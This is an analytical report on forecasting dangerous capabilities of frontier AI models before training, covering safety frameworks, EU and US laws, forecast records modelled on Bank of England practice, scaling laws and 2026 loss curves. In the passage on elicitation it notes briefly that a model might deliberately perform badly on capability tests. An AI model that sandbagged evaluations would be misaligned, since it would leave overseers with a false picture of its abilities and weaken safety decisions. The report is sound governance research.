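Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 called for early warning evaluations, each with an alert level meant to show when a model might become dangerous before the next round of tests. To set that level, Google DeepMind has to start from an existing model and predict how much it could improve between rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80 per cent of a set of tasks, and that scores can rise by 25 points between rounds. The alert level should then be 55 per cent or lower. If progress speeds up unexpectedly and scores rise by 40 points, the alert could come too late.

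### Laws and international commitments

Companies made the first international promises on the subject at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The developers that signed the legally non-binding Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to monitor how close a model was to the thresholds they set. Assessing risks before training almost always requires some prediction, but the signatories could decide when such an assessment was appropriate, and they did not have to publish the prediction or check it later.

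The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to define tiers of risk for its models and to estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. The signatory must also justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

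A signatory sends its framework, with these estimates, to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. At least once a year, the company must reassess whether the framework's measures are adequate and whether it has followed them, but it does not have to compare its earlier estimates with the dates when its models passed a tier. The AI Office could make that comparison, since it receives each version of the framework, but the Code does not require it to.

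The estimate is also not tied to a specific training run. A company could tell the AI Office that it expects to pass the next tier in six to eighteen months, then start two large runs in that period without forecasting the result of either. Because each company defines its own tiers, two companies' estimates may refer to different capabilities.

The AI Act itself requires a simpler forecast, of how much computation a model's training will use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ training operations, the level above which the law presumes systemic risk. Developers often know this before training ends, since they allocate computation in advance. Officials learn from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

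California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. SB 53 does not require developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training. Neither does New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble the California law.

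GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This helps explain why the American laws focus on thresholds, tests and published policies, and contain so little about forecasting. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing severe risks, including through internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

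### Proposals to share information before training

In the United States, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies developing the largest models to tell the federal government about their current and planned training and how they would protect the resulting models. The order covered training inputs and the results of safety tests, but not predictions of what a planned model would be able to do. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

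Developers have since made their own proposals. According to Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

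A company could obey such a limit without forecasting by watching the loss and stopping training when it got too low, but by then it would already have weights to protect. A forecast would let it choose a smaller run or finish the monitoring work first.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computation. Anthropic released its own figures as an example. All three measures describe what a company is doing now, but a sudden shift of computation towards training might warn outsiders that a larger model is coming.

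*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Forecasting is not one of the five, but a speed limit would be hard to apply without estimating how fast the next model will improve. Embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, could also be well placed to see a forecast before training begins. Anthropic has started working with some, and Amodei writes that a White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry.

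A fuller version of these ideas, still a proposal, would have developers share the computation they expect to use and the capabilities they expect to get, both before a run starts and as it proceeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tells a regulator in January that it plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sees a 30 per cent chance that the model will reach the developer's highest threshold for cyberattacks. In March it decides to double the computation and raises the estimate to 45 per cent. The regulator would learn of the greater danger in time to ask for better security. If the model turned out stronger than expected, a reviewer could also separate the effect of the extra computation from mistakes in judgment, much as the Bank of England's staff did when they reran an old inflation forecast with actual energy prices.

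The main objection to sharing forecasts early is that training plans are commercially valuable and could help competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. A forecast of a large jump might also encourage rivals to hurry. Both problems are smaller if the forecast goes only to a regulator or embedded evaluators, though the public would then have to trust those recipients to use it. A developer that expects a regulator to act on its forecast also has a reason to make the forecast look safe. Sharing the forecast early removes that temptation only if somebody later compares it with the finished model.

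### What each source requires

A complete system would have four steps: the developer makes a forecast, someone independent makes or approves it, someone later checks it against the result, and a seriously wrong forecast changes what the developer must do. The table shows which of these steps each framework or law includes.

| Source | Forecast | Independent forecaster | Later audit of the forecast | Consequence for a miss |
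|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Indirectly, through expected acceleration and the promise about competitors | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thresholds depend on tests of actual models | Not applicable to test-based thresholds | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Indirectly, through alert levels between tests | No | No | No |
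| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No, but risk assessment before training "as appropriate" | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes, of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | No, though a company may use joint forecasts | No | No |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | No | No | No | No |

SB 53 could give some legal force to a developer's voluntary promise to forecast. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework. If a company committed in its framework to forecasting before every training run, it could be fined for skipping a forecast, though not for getting one wrong.

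## What a forecast should state before training begins

No major company framework or law sets out in detail what a capability forecast for a particular training run should contain. The closest thing to a list is in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which argues that regulators should make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and forecasts, and that outside experts should review them. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the prediction of a new model's capabilities "a fun guessing game".

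Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions. They think nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions, so their rule would probably stop much of today's frontier training. A forecast record is a less strict requirement. It is a dated statement of what the developer expects, what it assumes and how it will score the result, and nobody can change it later. The version proposed here combines part of Barnett and Thiergart's list with central bank practice, and it has not been tested as a whole.

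A developer could keep the record secret and still prove that the text had not changed, by leaving a copy with a regulator or publishing a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and an edited version would produce a different string.

### Defining the outcome

A forecast that the next model will be "much better at hacking" is too vague to be proved wrong. The developer should name a test, specify its version and predict a score. If it doesn't choose the test in advance, it can later pick whichever result suits the forecast, and nobody will learn how good the forecast was. Barnett and Thiergart would also have the developer explain why the test is a good stand-in for the real danger. A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the real attack another way.

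A developer should choose in advance which version of a test will be used to score the forecast, because tests can change later, for example when evaluators repair broken tasks. Official growth figures are also revised after they are first published. Bank of England staff compare growth forecasts with the figures as they stand three years later, and they found that the forecasts looked more accurate against the first published figures.

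The record should also describe the elicitation, including the tools, the number of attempts and whether evaluators may train the model further. Otherwise, a score below the forecast could mean either that the forecasters overestimated the model or that the evaluators failed to bring out its full ability. To assess misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Knowing how much elicitation is enough is harder for a model that might act on its own, because it could deliberately do badly.

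A forecast should state when the developer fixed it and when evaluators will run the test. Readers need the first date to tell whether the forecasters had already seen promising results from the run. If the forecast doesn't give a test date, the developer could keep testing with better tools until the model reaches the predicted score. Forecasts also tend to be less accurate when the gap between the dates is longer. In 2015–25, the root mean squared error of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts was 0.2 percentage points for the current quarter, 2.4 for a year ahead and 3.3 for two years ahead.

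### Giving probabilities

The developer should give a median, the value it thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and a range with a stated probability. If it writes only "about 54 per cent", readers can't tell whether a score of 65 is an ordinary error or a serious one. The Bank of England's central forecast is a mode, the single most likely outcome. When large overshoots are more likely than large undershoots, results will tend to exceed the mode even if the forecasters have judged the risks correctly, so their forecasts will look biased. If they gave medians and judged the risks correctly, results would fall above and below the forecasts about equally often.

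A safety team cannot tell from a median and a range how likely the model is to cross a capability threshold. Two forecasters could both expect a score of 54 per cent, while one sees a 1 per cent chance of reaching 70 and the other a 20 per cent chance. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* calculated such probabilities from the Bank's fan charts, including the chance that inflation would exceed its target, and then tested them. Developers should state the probability of crossing each threshold directly, because companies often define capability thresholds in words rather than as scores. They should also write down what result would count as crossing each threshold, because otherwise they could reinterpret it after seeing the model.

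### When the plan changes

Suppose a developer forecasts a model's score, then trains it with twice the planned computation, and the model scores higher than forecast. This does not show that the forecasters were wrong, because their forecast assumed less computation. To check the forecast, reviewers need to rerun the original forecasting method with the actual computation. Any remaining gap between the new prediction and the model's score comes from the method, the forecasters' judgement or some other change to the plan. Reviewers cannot make this comparison unless the developer recorded the planned computation and kept a working copy of the method.

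Of the assumptions a forecast depends on, the amount of computation is the easiest to record because it is a single number. Barnett and Thiergart think forecasters should also track the model's design, the quality of its data, the training setup and improvements in algorithms. For post-training, a developer could record the computation, the kinds of task and the methods it plans to use. It should also list the tools it expects the finished model to have. If the developer invents a better method halfway through the run, reviewers will know that the plan changed, even if they cannot measure the effect precisely.

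The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) shows how a forecaster can fix and publish such assumptions. The Bank took its paths for interest rates and wholesale energy prices from financial markets, averaged over the 15 working days to 27 October. It also printed its July forecasts beside the new ones. Forecast inflation at the end of 2027 had risen from 2.1 to 4.0 per cent, and the assumed interest rate for that date from 4.2 to 4.9 per cent. Market gas prices were about 65 per cent higher than before the July report. Readers could therefore see that the Bank had revised its forecast mainly because energy prices had risen, and much less because it had changed its view of how the economy works.

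When Bank of England staff review an old forecast, they take the difference between each assumed path and what happened, and usually run it through the models in use when the Bank made the forecast. This shows how much of the error came from the assumptions, given what the Bank believed at the time. Rerunning the 2021 forecast on a newer model, as they did for energy prices, cannot show this. A developer that overwrote its forecasting method with every improvement could not run the same check, because it would have only the newest version.

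Assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. In the staff's example, investors expect higher interest rates because they expect the government to borrow more. The Bank would include the higher rates in its forecast but leave out the borrowing because the government has not announced it, and so might predict too little growth. A developer could make a similar mistake by assuming a larger pretraining run and an unchanged post-training run when it does not have enough chips for both.

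A developer could blame almost any missed forecast on a changed assumption. That excuse is weaker for a developer than for a central bank, because the developer decides how much computation to use. One proposed remedy is to make two forecasts, one assuming that the training plan holds and another allowing for the chance that it will change. The first is better for testing the forecasting method, but the second matters more for safety because the model that thieves could steal is the one actually trained, even if it differs from the plan.

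### Judgement, comparison and scoring

Forecasters rarely publish exactly what their forecasting models produce. Coroneo recommends that they record why they made each adjustment, so that reviewers can later see whether it helped. The developer should therefore keep the unadjusted figure beside the final one. Without the unadjusted figure, reviewers cannot tell whether an error came from the method or the adjustment.

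The Bank of England's results show why it helps to know what difference judgement makes to a forecast. When Bank staff ran the COMPASS model without added judgement, its errors for growth in the year to the current quarter were nearly three times the Bank's, partly because judgement had helped so much during the pandemic. For inflation two and three years ahead, the model alone was about as accurate as the Bank. The staff used an improved version of COMPASS that did not exist for most of the period, so the comparison may overstate the model's accuracy.

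A comparison forecast shows whether the developer's own forecast was worth the effort. Coroneo notes that very simple forecasts are often hard to beat consistently. For the comparison, a developer could extend the trend in its earlier models' scores, ask outside forecasters, or do both. It can reconstruct the trend later from old data, but it must collect outside forecasts before the forecasters know the result. Where possible, the forecasts being compared should use the same assumptions about the run. Otherwise the developer might appear to beat outsiders only because it knew how large the run would be.

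The developer should state who will run the test, how they will score the forecast, and what will happen if the test becomes unusable or the run never finishes. If it leaves these choices until later, it can pick the scoring rule that makes its forecast look best. It should also keep records of cancelled runs, marked as unscored, so that others can see how often it cancelled a run after an alarming forecast.

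### Fan charts and scenarios

Economists disagree about how a forecaster should describe uncertainty. Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to replace its fan charts with scenarios. This proposal was a main theme of the responses summarised in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026).

Scenarios explain what could go wrong better than fan charts do. Kate Barker, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, complained in the collection *The Bernanke Review: Responses from Bank of England Watchers* (2024) that fan charts "mash all the uncertainties together". The Bank's November scenarios separate some of them. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 5.5 per cent if energy prices rise sharply again and workers and firms respond strongly, and 3.6 per cent if demand weakens. Barker also recalled that the committee widened the charts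 during the financial crisis but never thought it appropriate to say it had become less uncertain.

The case for keeping probability ranges is that people can check them. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, pointed out in the same collection that people can test whether, over a long period, inflation has fallen within each band of the charts as often as it should. He saw no clear way to do this for scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, so if those conditions never occur, the forecaster can say it was only a possibility. Charles Goodhart, another former committee member, added that there are a huge number of possible scenarios and that choosing among them is "even more ad hoc than the fan chart".

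Because the fan charts gave ranges, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) could later test their calibration in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*. If a chart is well calibrated, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. In these preliminary results, the inflation charts were fairly well calibrated, but the growth charts did well only in the near term. Bernanke was right that the committee had little explicit basis for adjusting the charts, but the inflation charts still had some use. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it with very wide ranges. Aikman and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are.

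Coroneo regards the two methods as complementary, since scenarios show the effects of particular risks and probability forecasts cover the full range of outcomes. In April 2026 the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty about the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). By November it was publishing a central forecast with fan charts as well as two scenarios. It now bases the width of the fan charts on forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and the committee no longer tilts them to show which risks it thinks are greater.

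Developers need probabilities more than central banks do, because they make few forecasts of large training runs and need to be able to score each one. But a security team cannot work out what to prepare for from a probability alone. In the 2024 collection, Shamik Dhar, chief economist at BNY Mellon Investment Management, described a way to combine probabilities with scenarios. His team gives each scenario a probability and its own range of outcomes, then merges them into a single fan chart. A developer could do the same for its training run, provided that its scenarios together covered all the main possibilities. It could then score the merged forecast, and its security team could use the scenarios to see where the danger came from.

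### An illustrative record for cyberattack capability

The developer and numbers in the following record are invented. The developer thinks there is a 75 per cent chance it will keep to its plan and a 25 per cent chance it will double the computation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and test | Share of 200 unpublished tasks solved; each requires breaking into a well-defended test network; test version fixed on 4 January |
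| Elicitation | Model without safety training; standard hacking tools; ten attempts per task; four weeks' work by specialists |
| Dates | Forecast fixed on 8 January; training starts on 18 January; test in June |
| Conditioning assumptions | 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, a fifth of them for post-training; same data sources as the last model, with more code; post-training on software tasks but not on hacking |
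| Method's output | Median of 48 per cent |
| Judgement | Add 6 points, because a new post-training method did well in small trials |
| Forecast if the plan holds | Median of 54 per cent; 80 per cent range of 40 to 68 |
| Forecast allowing for a change of plan | Median of 56 per cent; 80 per cent range of 41 to 71 |
| Chance of crossing the lower threshold (a score of 50 per cent) | 64 per cent if the plan holds; 70 per cent overall |
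| Chance of crossing the higher threshold (a score of 70 per cent) | 7 per cent if the plan holds; 11 per cent overall |
| Comparison forecast | Trend from the last four models: 46 per cent, or 52 with twice the computation |
| Scoring | Outside evaluators run the test, check the score against both ranges and score the threshold probabilities; a cancelled run stays on file as unscored |

The overall forecast combines two scenarios, as Dhar describes. If the developer doubles the computation, the median forecast rises to 62 per cent and the chance of crossing the higher threshold rises to 23 per cent. The overall chance of crossing it is therefore 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 23, or about 11 per cent. Each scenario has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 11 points, or a variance of 121. The difference between the two medians adds 12 to the variance, so the combined standard deviation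 is the square root of 133, or about 11.5 points.

Suppose the developer does double the computation in March, and the finished model solves 73 per cent of the tasks in June. That score crosses the higher threshold and is 19 points above the original plan's median. Reviewers rerun the saved method with the extra computation, keep the same 6-point adjustment, and get a median of 62 and a range of 48 to 76. The extra computation explains 8 of the 19 points, and the other 11 are within the error the forecasters had allowed for. Their adjustment moved the forecast in the right direction, and their forecast was much closer to the result than the trend's 52.

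The overall forecast still missed, because 73 is above its range. The developer had allowed for a larger run but thought it fairly unlikely. When it decided to double the computation in March, it could have added a new dated entry and left the January one unchanged. The new entry would have raised the forecast chance of crossing the higher threshold from 11 to 23 per cent three months before the test, giving the security team a reason to strengthen its protections while the model was still in training.

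## Predicting training loss and test scores from earlier models

In the invented record for cyberattack capability, the forecasting method gave a median score of 48 per cent before adjustment. A developer can produce such a number by predicting the new model's pretraining loss from the losses of much smaller models, then converting that loss into a test score. Developers have predicted loss well when they kept their training methods fixed. Converting loss into a score is less reliable, and heavy post-training has made it even harder.

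### How a scaling law predicts loss

Researchers measure a model's loss on text it has not seen. They look up the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, they then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

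A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to the resources used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), whose first author is now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that loss fell in a regular way as models, datasets and computation grew. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form of the law is

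L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the computation used in training. E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, since nobody can predict every word of a text. The other term is the part that computation can reduce, and α sets how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ operations and first trains three small models, with these invented results:

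| Computation (operations) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.300 |
| 10²¹ | 1.066 |
| 10²² | 0.901 |

Loss falls by 0.234 over the first tenfold increase in computation and by 0.165 over the next. The second fall is 0.71 times the first, so each tenfold increase leaves about 71 per cent of the reducible loss. Therefore 10^(−α) is 0.71, and α is about 0.15. The first increase removed 29 per cent of the smallest model's reducible loss, which was 0.234, so its reducible loss was about 0.80. The remaining 0.50 of its loss is E. With C in units of 10²⁰ operations, A is 0.80.

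The planned run is a million of these units. Its reducible loss is 0.80 × (10⁶)^(−0.15), or about 0.10, and its predicted loss is 0.60.

Small measurement errors grow over such a long extrapolation. If the developer had measured the third model's loss as 0.906 instead of 0.901, the same calculation would give about 0.63 for the planned run, so a measurement error of 0.005 would shift the forecast by about 0.03.

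Real developers reduce this problem by training many more small models. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. They then trained a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed one four times its size that had used the same amount of computation. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a fault in one of the three methods Hoffmann's team had used to estimate its scaling law. The team had reported an uncertainty so small that justifying it would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

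The best-known demonstration on a frontier model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted an equation of the same form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on internal company code that it had kept out of training. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. The small models were trained with the same methods as GPT-4, which is the main condition for a scaling law to work.

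### From loss to a test score

Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Weak models solve almost nothing, strong ones solve almost everything, and between the two the score can rise very quickly. One equation for such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^((L − M)/s))

where P is the pass rate, M is the loss at which a model solves half the tasks, and s sets how gradual the rise is. Suppose earlier models suggest that M is 0.61 and s is 0.02 for a hacking test (also invented). A predicted loss of 0.60 then gives a pass rate of 62 per cent, while a loss of 0.63 gives 27 per cent. The tiny error in measuring one small model has moved the final forecast by 35 percentage points, easily enough to put it on the wrong side of a capability threshold.

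The same error would hardly matter on a much easier test. If M were 0.80, both losses would give a pass rate above 99 per cent. A test is most useful for judging a threshold when pass rates are not close to 0 or 100 per cent, but its score is also hardest to predict in that range.

OpenAI reduced the problem for GPT-4 by predicting the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged across the short programming problems in HumanEval. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent, so forecasters can see progress while the ordinary score is still close to zero. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and recorded its predictions before training finished.

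The predictions were mostly accurate, but they left out the 15 hardest problems. A small model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm, and an estimate based on one or two successes is very noisy. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

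Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's accuracy on a set of science questions in two steps, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted this into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of computation and only slightly underestimated the model's actual accuracy. The probability of the correct answers is a better basis for this forecast than loss on general text, because it depends directly on the skill being tested.

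In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used a similar method with small models that together required about 1 per cent as much computation as the models they wanted to predict. On four multiple-choice tests, they predicted the accuracy of two larger models to within 2 percentage points. Their errors were larger on tests whose scores fluctuated more during training.

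Outsiders rarely have a set of small models from the same developer. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead collected the test scores of about 100 publicly available models. A few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in their scores. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into these factors, but the factors predicted performance on harder tasks in much the same way across families. They could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. Before a model is trained, those simpler scores don't exist yet, so a forecaster has to predict them first.

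More recent studies disagree about how often these predictions work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed earlier results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. In other cases, scores fell as models improved, jumped suddenly, moved erratically or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could completely change the pattern.

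Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They kept the ratio of data to model size constant and predicted accuracy directly from training compute. This worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, where errors in the first prediction carry over into the second. The two results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training conditions closely, while Lourie, Hu and Cho studied what happens when conditions vary. A developer can control its small experiments just as closely, but its next frontier model will often differ from them in ways the developer has not tested.

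### Whether sudden jumps are real

The greatest risk to a forecast is a skill that is absent in every small model and then appears in a large one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such skills emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and argued that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) could barely do simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at that size.

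In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many sudden jumps in test scores come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per digit it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score.

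"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly as the models got larger when answers were scored by how far they were from the correct one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing similarly strict scores.

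All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump in test scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The pattern persisted with scores that gave credit for assigning more probability to the right answer, so those scores would have given a forecaster little warning on those tests.

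For dangerous capabilities, a jump caused by strict scoring can still be a real jump in danger. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network has not broken in. If success at each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the attacker's chance of completing all ten rises from 11 to 60 per cent, as in the arithmetic example. Scoring the steps separately doesn't make the threat more gradual, but it lets the developer anticipate the jump. The developer could forecast the success rate at each step and use those rates to calculate the chance of completing the whole attack. This calculation assumes that success at one step does not affect the next and that small models can sometimes do each step. If one step needs a skill that no small model has, the forecast will be too uncertain to rely on.

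*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that training small models directly on a task can make some skills emerge in weaker models than they otherwise would. The researchers could then predict whether a skill would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation, a much smaller extrapolation than the ten-thousandfold one OpenAI made for GPT-4's loss.

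### The loss curves of 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had almost no recent loss figures from the leading American companies. OpenAI released its loss record that November, and Pachocki (2026) explained why in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

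Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. According to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had 0.761. A model that OpenAI had not released was at 0.732. In terms of probability, GPT-4o gave the correct next token about 40 per cent on average, GPT-6.2 Astra 47 per cent and the unreleased model 48 per cent. (These are geometric averages, which correspond to averaging the logarithms.)

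Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration since February for METR by fitting two straight lines to the released models. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

A forecaster using the older trend would have made a large error. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 in the nine months from February to November, compared with almost 0.12 at the newer rate of 0.156 a year. The unreleased model, which METR did not use in its fit, had a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. That gain would have taken about 16 months at the older rate.

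Some of the pattern might come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admitted it had used only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, models before and after the change are not strictly comparable. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the early progress. But the tokenizer changed about two years before the turning point, so it can't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

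There is also an ordinary explanation for the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. In gw's account, a model from about March 2026, known internally as Spud, combined two years of research, and OpenAI then had plenty of unused computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw considers this the default explanation, which other explanations must improve on, but does not claim that it is certainly true.

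The next forecast depends on which explanation is right. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI systems are speeding up research, as Amodei believes they are across the industry, the fast trend may continue or steepen. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, loss would fall in six months to about 0.72 at the older rate or about 0.65 at the newer rate. On the invented hacking test above, those losses would give pass rates of less than 1 per cent and about 12 per cent.

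Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December. As 机器之心 reports them, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview to 0.225 for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. According to Techkoll, METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict better.

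Both companies' curves plot loss against time, so neither is a scaling law. Raschka said he would still like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training computation. Without such a plot, outsiders can extend the trend but cannot work out what loss a planned run of a given size should reach.

### How post-training breaks the link between loss and scores

Anthropic published its losses alongside scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Its comparison included OpenAI's models. 机器之心 gives these figures:

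| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used heavily to make o1 and o3 reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a forecaster who looked only at loss would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Anthropic's three Sonnet models improved by more than 10 points with essentially no change in loss.

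Loss still helps predict test scores when models have similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had heavy reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. Anthropic's 2026 models also tend to score higher as loss falls, but the size of the gain varies widely for a given drop in loss. Loss fell by 0.002 from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and the index rose by 4.7 points. Loss fell three times as much from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, but the index rose by only 2 points.

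OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026, but METR found no matching speed-up in the Epoch index or in an index of its own. Three METR researchers suggest a reason in a research note from 5 December, described by Techkoll. A model can score higher without predicting text any better if it makes better use of its output tokens, the text it generates while working on a problem, for example in a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in this way before 2026 and more through pretraining afterwards, which would explain why overall scores kept rising at a similar pace.

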